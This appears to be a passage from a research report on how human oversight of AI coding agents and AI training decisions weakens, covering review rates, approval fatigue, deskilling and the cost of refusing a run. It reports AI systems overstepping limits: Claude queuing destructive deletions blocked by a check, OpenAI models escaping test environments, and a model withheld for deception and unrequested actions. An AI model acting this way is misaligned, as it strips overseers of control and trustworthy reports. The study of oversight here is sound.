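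The study examines pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project merges if it accepts them. Projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Bodkin and colleagues compared October 2025 through June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. They counted only reviews, comments and merges within eight weeks of submission, so that older pull requests had no extra time to collect comments.

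They looked for three traces of AI use:

- text that coding tools add to a change, such as "Generated with Claude Code"
- submission by an account that belongs to a coding agent
- a branch name (the label of a working copy of the code) that begins the way a particular tool's branches do

By the second quarter of 2026, they found such traces in 17% of submitted changes. The true share is higher, because some tools don't leave traces and some ways of merging erase them.

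Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call fleet operators. Each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, a volume that suggests automation, although the researchers did not check whether AI wrote the changes. The table gives the share of merged changes that a person other than the author reviewed. It also gives the number of line-specific comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of reviewed code.

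| Kind of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | about 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Fleet operators | about 49% | 20% | about 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review rates are weaker evidence than they look. They count every change equally, so a few very busy projects dominate them. When Bodkin and colleagues averaged across projects, giving more weight to those with more core contributors, the gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappeared, and both review rates were 78% in June 2026. Much of the fall in the fleet operators' review rate comes from projects that were new or little used in 2024. Among 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of the fleet operators' changes in June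 2026.

The fall in comments is better supported, since it also appears in those 332 repositories, where the rate for changes without detected AI use dropped from 4.0 to 2.1. The figures for fleet operators are less informative because only 3% to 7% of their changes received any such comment.

The drop in comments per line suggests that reviewers have become less attentive, but does not prove it. In early 2024, the average reviewed change without detected AI use had about 370 lines and 1.4 comments. In June 2026, it had about 600 lines and 1.1 comments. Most of the drop therefore comes from changes getting longer, rather than from reviewers writing fewer comments. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which need little reading.

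Reviewers may also have had less to say because an AI tool had already fixed the obvious mistakes or an AI reviewer had already pointed them out. The study did not count comments in a review's general summary, and a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare how many flaws reviewers missed before and after, as the experiments on automation bias did.

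Still, the figures are what we would expect if reviewers' time had not kept up with the amount of code. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Reading every line as closely as before would have taken reviewers far more hours, and the data contain no evidence that they spent them.

Unlike many open-source projects, an AI company pays its reviewers and can order them to read a change. Open-source contributors may also have reasons to hide their use of AI. But AI writes over 80% of the code Anthropic merges, so the strain on its reviewers is probably greater. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In July 2026, Cherny set out a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic at one where automatic reviews check the code and people deal only with exceptions. At such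 a company, a falling comment rate would be unsurprising because most changes would never reach a human reviewer.

### Approval fatigue

In code review, a person makes a few large decisions each day. Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command or deleting a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

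Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve that many. To test whether users would notice a bad one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, told them they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

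Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate for these commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that examines each action and blocks risky ones stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%. If we take the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject as a rough false refusal rate, and suppose 5% of requests are dangerous, 4.5% of the approved requests would still be dangerous. The two rates come from different groups of people, but approval with rates like these would hardly change what the agent does.

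Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default, and customers who trust automatic approval can use Claude for longer. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs. People guarding their own files would probably do better. The test environment does less to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because it was equally artificial at the start and end of a session.

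Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that adds an approval request for every risk may therefore end up with less human review than one that asks rarely.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans surely went against a user's preference rather than containing a fault, so the 39% does not measure how often users detect faults. It does show that the same users are willing to refuse when a request is less frequent and covers something they care about.

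### From approving each step to interrupting

Experienced users tend to let the agent work and stop it when they want a change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where Claude stops.

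Anthropic reads the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's case. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude itself classified these reasons, and nobody measured how many errors users failed to interrupt.

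Whether users give up control when they stop approving each command depends on how quickly a mistake does damage. An agent may follow a wrong approach for twenty minutes, which gives a user who is watching time to step in. But a command that deletes a database finishes in a second, so something has to stop it before it runs. If the person who used to approve each command caught only one in seven dangerous ones, an automatic check can replace that approval with little loss.

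The time this saves could go to decisions that need a person. The research lead could spend an afternoon reading the reward code instead of approving 200 file operations. But the saved time can also go into producing more. Among customers on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans, those who used automatic approval completed about 25% more pull requests. The difference may partly reflect which customers chose to use it, but someone still has to review the additional changes.

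For single commands, then, people probably use their attention better by interrupting the AI system when needed than by approving each command, provided that a reliable check blocks irreversible ones. This argument does not extend to starting a successor's main training run. Requests to start one are rare, so fatigue is no reason to stop requiring approval, and a flaw in the reward may not produce any sign during the run that would prompt someone to interrupt it.

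### Approvals that lasted seconds

Two well-known cases outside AI development show how little time an approval can take when a system produces decisions in bulk.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender is a machine-learning tool that scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which someone can become a target. The magazine's sources were six intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University, and it reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people at its peak. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

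At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If, for illustration, a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. A check that the target is male would remove only the women among them. The reports do not establish that every name received this check or led to a strike.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions. The IDF did not say how long these examinations took.

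Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the officers' and the IDF's accounts partly compatible. They differ over what analysts do after the system produces its initial output. The officers described what they did, while the IDF described what its rules require, so both could be accurate. The officers were anonymous, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used such tools, so outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second check was. Human Rights Watch warns that people tend to rely too heavily on such systems when they are under pressure to produce many targets quickly. The officers who set the threshold score also affect that pressure, because a lower threshold gives the same analysts more names to check.

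The other case concerns the American health insurer Cigna, whose PxDx system was reported on by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna covered for that condition. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

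Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. A patient may still have to pay the bill, however, and since treatment had already been given, no medical emergency required an answer in seconds.

A patient who read that a Cigna doctor had reviewed the claim would have been misled about what the doctor had done. If the claim only required matching two codes, a second may have been enough, but the doctor's signature added nothing to the match. If the claim needed medical judgement, nobody could have exercised it in 1.2 seconds.

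The research lead's two-page summary is perhaps 1,000 words long and takes about four minutes to read. If the company's records show that she approved it 20 seconds after opening it, she did not read it first. A gap of an hour would be weaker evidence that she did read it, because she might have spent most of that hour in a meeting.

### Which deadlines a developer can relax

Some deadlines come from the technology. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried during a long session to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check blocked the commands before they ran. If the deletions had started, no manager could have given a human approver more time. A developer can only prepare for such cases by restricting what agents may delete, keeping backups and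 letting automatic checks act first.

Other deadlines come from competition. A release date, a quarterly target or a rival's announcement can leave the research lead with one afternoon for a decision that needs three days, but her company can move the deadline.

The burden of allowing more time for review depends on the number of decisions. If the company starts six major runs a year and allows three extra days for each, it loses at most 18 days a year, and its chips can do other work during the delays. Allowing an extra hour for every code change in the earlier example would occupy seven more full-time reviewers every week. Extra time is easiest to provide for the few large approvals, where a missed flaw would probably do the most harm.

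Companies have a serious argument against slowing down alone. Anthropic accepts that a single developer could pause immediately, but expects that this would mainly change who leads. It thinks it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This argument applies to pauses in frontier work long enough to change who leads. It is much weaker against a three-day review, which reduces a company's lead only slightly.

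But small delays add up, and a company that is falling behind its competitors will be tempted to cut them. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question staff about the work those staff have approved, and they recognize that this proposal faces the same danger. They think the strongest protection is external rules that bind all competing developers. They also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which suggests that rivals can push each other towards caution as well as speed.

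Until such rules exist, each company decides how much time its approvers get. The research lead's employer can give her the three days without asking a competitor or a regulator. She could use that time to review the reward code and the trial logs, if she can still understand them.

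## Whether the reviewer knows enough to judge

Three extra days won't help the research lead much if she cannot tell from the reward code what it will teach the model. An approval step does not test whether she understands the code. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out, a person who understands nothing about an agent's output can still satisfy a rule that only requires people to approve or reject it.

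Looking at the evidence is not enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, faulty in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or faulty in a way that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed a fault when the checks failed, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Others had evidence of the fault in front of them and misread it, so telling them to look harder would probably not have helped.

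### Three kinds of knowledge

An approver needs to know the field, the particular system and its history, and the ways in which AI-prepared work tends to go wrong. Each kind of knowledge would prompt a different question about the proposal to train a successor:

| Knowledge of | Question for the agents or the team |
|---|---|
| The field | A model can save steps by working better or by checking less. What in this reward separates the two? |
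| This system and its history | Earlier bonuses for speed led our models to skip steps. What have we changed since then? |
| How AI-prepared work fails | How many rewards did the agents try before this one, and which practice tasks did they never open? |

People often have one kind of knowledge without the others. A machine learning professor who joined the company last week would ask about the reward but not know about the earlier bonuses. The engineer who remembers those bonuses may believe the agents' report that they searched every practice task. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their specialty, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

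These kinds of knowledge probably go out of date at different speeds. The principles of reinforcement learning change slowly, but every run adds to the system's history, and each new model has its own typical mistakes. In the tests described earlier, the share of overstated conclusions ranged from about a quarter to nine tenths, depending on the model. An approver who has learned how far to trust one agent may therefore misjudge the next.

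A reviewer's knowledge is also limited by what the field itself understands. Bodkin and colleagues would expect the people responsible for a piece of AI research to have a thorough grasp of its design, how the code behaves and how the team did the work, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They do not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the whole industry understands those poorly. They contrast this with fields such as nuclear power, where regulators certify people's knowledge of systems that rest on well-understood theory. The research lead could know everything known about reinforcement learning and still be unable to predict what the successor will learn. She has to rely on trials, and her knowledge is most useful for judging whether a trial could have revealed the problem.

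### How automation removes practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* how people lose this kind of knowledge. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft where a machine controls the process and a person watches, ready to take over. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies.

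Bainbridge argues that skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for months will be out of practice when the machine fails, and a failing process needs more skill than a normal one. Operators also come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, which watching does not replace. Someone who has been running a process by hand already knows its state, while a monitor has to work it out first. Bainbridge also points out that the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually its former operators, who rely on skills from the old job that the next generation will not have. Supervision can therefore look adequate for years before it weakens.

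The research lead probably learned what rewards do by writing some and watching them fail. A researcher who joins the company now may hand that work to agents from the first day. Agents also handle some of the emergencies that Bainbridge expected to be left to human operators. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude text about the incident and access to the cluster, and Claude found the responsible setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally have taken an engineer two to three days, but the engineer would have learned how the parts of the system fit together. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

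Unlike Bainbridge's operator, the research lead who gives approval doesn't have to take over the training run by hand within minutes, and she can ask colleagues for help. But she still has to recognise a bad reward, and people learn to do that through much the same practice as they learn to take over by hand.

### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them do it. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without using AI.

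Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, but all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which matters most for reviewing code. Programmers without the assistant hit a median of three errors during the tasks, versus one for those with it. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught people how the library works. They did not plan the comparison between question types in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall difference.

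They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers with the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
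| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The programmers chose these approaches themselves and the groups are tiny, so the more skilled ones may just have asked more questions. Still, the two programmers in the group with the highest average score had let the assistant write their code. They spent four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything, which suggests that someone can let an assistant write code and still understand it.

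The session took about an hour, and the participants had less reason to learn the library than employees who needed it for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which require even less effort from the user, to reduce learning further, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also concerned skills that people had not yet acquired, so it is more relevant to new researchers at an AI company than to a research lead who learned the work before agents could do it.

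### Experienced doctors after routine AI use

The evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

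Working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians' unassisted performance declines after they use AI.

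However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres, and the number of examinations, counting those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The additional patients came from waiting lists and may have differed from earlier ones. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

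Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, especially for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but searched less carefully.

A later trial in Norway is consistent with this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared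 once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors.

Neither change was statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. That would not help the research lead much, because she works with agents every day.

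### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim in their August 2026 position paper: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who leave the work to agents get worse at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and doubting results because they have fewer occasions to do so. These people also lose track of what the agents are doing and become less able to intervene. Training agents on people's approvals, which can reward confident wording, may weaken the overseer's judgement further.

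Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss and reduced vigilance, as well as programmers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged. As initial evidence, they also cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. That finding does not show that the writers became worse at judging essays. The cycle in which training and weak oversight reinforce each other is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential cycle.

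Much of the evidence also comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than people who oversaw it. The Polish doctors, for example, still examined every patient themselves. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to spend months following people who approve agents' work and measure whether they miss more flaws over time. The closest result so far comes from Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which people refused fewer of them as a session went on. But fatigue could explain a decline within a single session, and sleep might reverse it.

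Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that oversight has to weaken people. A research lead who studies forty proposals a year may see more rewards than she could have written herself, and more ways for them to fail. The two programmers who questioned the assistant's code learned a great deal about it. The claim that oversight weakens people is more convincing for those who approve work without examining it than for those who use it to learn.

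### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define how much an overseer has to know. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person can understand about a task and still oversee it meaningfully and be accountable for the result. This minimum depends on the person's role. A software developer doesn't need to memorise syntax, for example, but must be able to reason about what the code has to guarantee, how it could fail and what its design is for.

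Lin and colleagues name three capacities an overseer must keep. The research lead needs verification to check that the trial results support the agents' claims. If the successor later starts submitting untested work, she needs reconstruction to work out which assumption was wrong. She needs boundary awareness to notice that a trial on a small model may be weak evidence about a much larger one.

Lacking the knowledge to judge a recommendation differs from automation bias, which is about how people respond to recommendations. An approver might resist every recommendation and still be unable to work out why a run failed. Another might defer too readily today but still know enough to recover. Warnings about trusting machines could help the second approver but would not give the first the missing knowledge.

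Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold rather than declining steadily. While AI assistance is available, it covers the gaps in people's understanding, so tests pass and work continues until something unusual requires the overseer to combine several pieces of knowledge at once. They argue for this claim but do not measure the effect. They illustrate it with a curve of falling understanding, but do not say at what level an AI developer's staff would cross the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the paper also leaves open how to apply the idea to companies building the most advanced models, and they propose oral examinations to fill that gap.

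A simple calculation makes part of the claim plausible. Suppose the research lead can find the flaw in the reward only if she can answer five separate questions. If she has a 90% chance of answering each one, independently of the others, she finds the flaw 59% of the time. At 70% per question, her chance drops to 17%, and at 50% it drops to 3%. Her ability to find the flaw falls much faster than her knowledge does, but without a sudden drop, so there is no obvious point at which a company could say that she no longer knows enough.

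### When the system judges better than the reviewer

Even a knowledgeable approver may eventually be unable to improve on the agents' judgement. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with its models' in real coding sessions from January to March 2026, in which the researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the tested model had suggested the better step.

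Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is informative because both faced the same moments. But the figures don't show that the models have better research judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers' decisions left room for improvement.

Two equally good researchers could produce a similar result. Suppose each makes a good choice 70% of the time, independently of the other. If we look only at moments when the first chose badly, the second will have done better in 70% of them. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one set or the other, a model that won 64% of the time on weak decisions and 20% on strong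 ones would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. Anthropic still considers research judgement a human advantage.

The advantage may not last, so it matters whether a person can improve the decisions of a system that is better on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

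Whether working together helped depended on whether the person or the AI system was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, and they did significantly better when it was to create something. An approval is a decision, so these findings are not encouraging for an approver whose agents know more than she does. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few of them resembled a review that lasts for days.

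### Adding errors or judging risk

One conclusion is that a human who approves a superior system's proposals mostly adds errors and should step aside. Error counts can support this, since even the careful approver in the earlier example made fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted everything.

Whether she does more harm than good depends on what the mistakes cost. With *b*, *d* and *f* standing as before for the share of flawed proposals, the detection rate and the false refusal rate, her refusals are worthwhile if a flawed run does more than

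*f*(1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*)

times as much harm as a false refusal. For the careful approver, this gives the figure of about 2.4 found earlier, so a less accurate judge than the agents can still be worth having when flawed runs are costly. If the agents improve until only 1% of proposals are flawed and her two rates stay the same, the figure rises to about 12. The case for stepping aside therefore grows stronger as the agents improve, unless the flaws that remain are much more harmful. If a refusal only means one more trial, it costs less, so the harm from a flawed run is more likely to exceed this multiple.

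It is often sensible to let the better judge make small decisions whose answers can be checked, such as the next step in finding a bug. A successor's main training run is different because part of the decision has no correct answer for the agents to find. Someone has to decide how much thoroughness to give up for speed and what chance of a harmful flaw is acceptable.

The other conclusion is that the approver should judge aims and acceptable risk. Bainbridge had already argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better, the operator can only judge at a higher level whether they are acceptable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a related idea from political philosophy, David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", which is the mistake of assuming that whoever knows more is entitled to rule. Even if the agents predict the effects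 of a reward better than anyone at the company, that doesn't entitle them to decide which risks people should bear. Likewise, the research lead's expertise helps her estimate a risk but does not by itself give her the right to impose it on the public.

One could reply that following a better judge is sometimes legitimate. Rost describes Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. People can rely on such an authority's track record without understanding its reasoning, but only if they can evaluate that record independently. An approver can check predictions about speed or cost soon after the run finishes, but she is much less able to check predictions about hidden flaws, because those flaws may never come to light.

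Judging risk also requires facts. Suppose the research lead thinks that getting a successor that skips its own checks would be 50 times as bad as forgoing a safe and faster one. She should then refuse any run with more than about a 2% chance of that flaw. If the agents put the chance at 1%, she will approve the run, even if the real chance is 4% and she should refuse. Her limit is the same in both cases, so if she can't check the estimate, the agents in effect decide for her.

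For large training decisions, the second conclusion is still the better one, but the approver must understand the proposal. The research lead has to know what the agents' estimate of the successor's behaviour rests on, which trial could have proved it wrong, and what the reward trades away, though she doesn't have to predict that behaviour better than they do. If neither the agents nor her colleagues can explain this to her, she doesn't know how large a risk she would be accepting. That is a good reason to refuse the run or approve only a small part of it, even if the agents are probably right.

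## The power to refuse and the legal tests of a real human decision

Suppose the research lead wants to refuse the run, either because she has found the flaw in the reward or because nobody can explain the reward to her. Her expertise let her reach that judgment, but whether she can stop the run depends on her position in the company. She has to be willing to refuse, and the run has to stop when she does.

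### What it costs to refuse

Approving the run is easier for her than refusing it, even when nothing can start without her signature. Few people ask why she approved, but if she refuses, she has to explain herself to the team whose work she has stopped and to whoever promised the successor by a certain date.

An earlier example helps to show how much this can matter. The research lead regarded a flawed run as twelve times as bad as a false refusal, so it made sense to refuse any proposal with more than about an 8% chance of being flawed. Now suppose that refusing also costs her something personally, whether or not she turns out to be right. If *H* is the harm from a flawed run, *C* the cost of a false refusal and *K* her personal cost, she will refuse only when the chance of a flaw is above

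(*C* + *K*) / (*H* + *C*).

If the harm to her from refusing is three times the harm of a false refusal, this limit rises from 8% to 31%. She now approves the run with the unexplained jump in one score, which she would have refused before because the jump raised the chance of a flaw to 24%. With the same bell curves as before and 10 flawed proposals in 200, her detection rate falls from 80% to 52%, and about five flawed runs go ahead instead of two. Training her to spot flaws would do little about the runs she now lets through, because she already sees the warning signs.

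Money already spent makes refusal even harder. Suppose a run costs $100 million and she sees the warning sign after $90 million has been spent. Stopping the run won't recover that money. Having only $10 million left to spend is a fair reason to finish a sound run, but it doesn't reduce the harm a flawed one would do. Her colleagues may still blame her for wasting $90 million if she stops it.

A superior may also have already made the decision. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments. The executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees could not stop the tests.

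*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, compares this kind of arrangement to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers understood that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail and advised against the launch, but they had no veto. The commentary proposes that a risky deployment, or a decision to continue development past a checkpoint, should need the agreement of four separate groups, each of which could also halt work in an emergency. It adds that a company can easily ignore such arrangements if it isn't committed to them.

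A formal veto doesn't protect people from the personal consequences of using it, or from fearing them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, a week after the company dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. They believe that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. It does not show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for trying to stop a run. But an approver who believes that the rules have changed without notice will be more cautious about objecting, whatever the true reasons for the dismissals were.

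### Refusing a release and refusing a run

Companies sometimes refuse at considerable cost. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to improve most at working without human help.

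OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model it had already spent the computing power to train, so the case is good evidence that past spending and a planned launch date don't always prevent a refusal. But this refusal was easier than the research lead's, because testers could observe the finished model misbehaving, whereas the successor model in her case does not exist yet. OpenAI also had a strong model to sell in the meantime, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The public accounts don't make clear whether anyone had tried to stop the training. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, but Ray and Gangwar describe only a cancelled release.

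OpenAI's decisions in August are closer to the research lead's. Besides the two-week pause described earlier, the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." By late October, the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

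A rule written in advance made part of this easier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, and that the policy therefore required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. An employee who wanted to delay Astra could point to the policy instead of defending a personal judgement, so the rule lowered *K* in the formula.

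OpenAI also made pausing the default when people are unsure about a highest-priority alert from its monitoring system. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The research lead's doubts, by contrast, will usually lead to an approval, because she has to make the case against the run. A company could reverse this by requiring the team that wants the run to resolve her doubts first.

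Competition adds to the pressure not to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing and argued that its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require a pause. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) warns that competition may push companies to stay at the frontier instead of investing in better control of their models. It also describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The binding external rules that Bodkin and colleagues favour would also make it easier for any one approver to refuse.

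### Blame without control

If the research lead signs and the run goes wrong, the company can blame the research lead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

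One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. The research lead's summary could mislead her in the same way if it reports that the agents ordered a check for copied evaluation questions and she assumes the check was complete.

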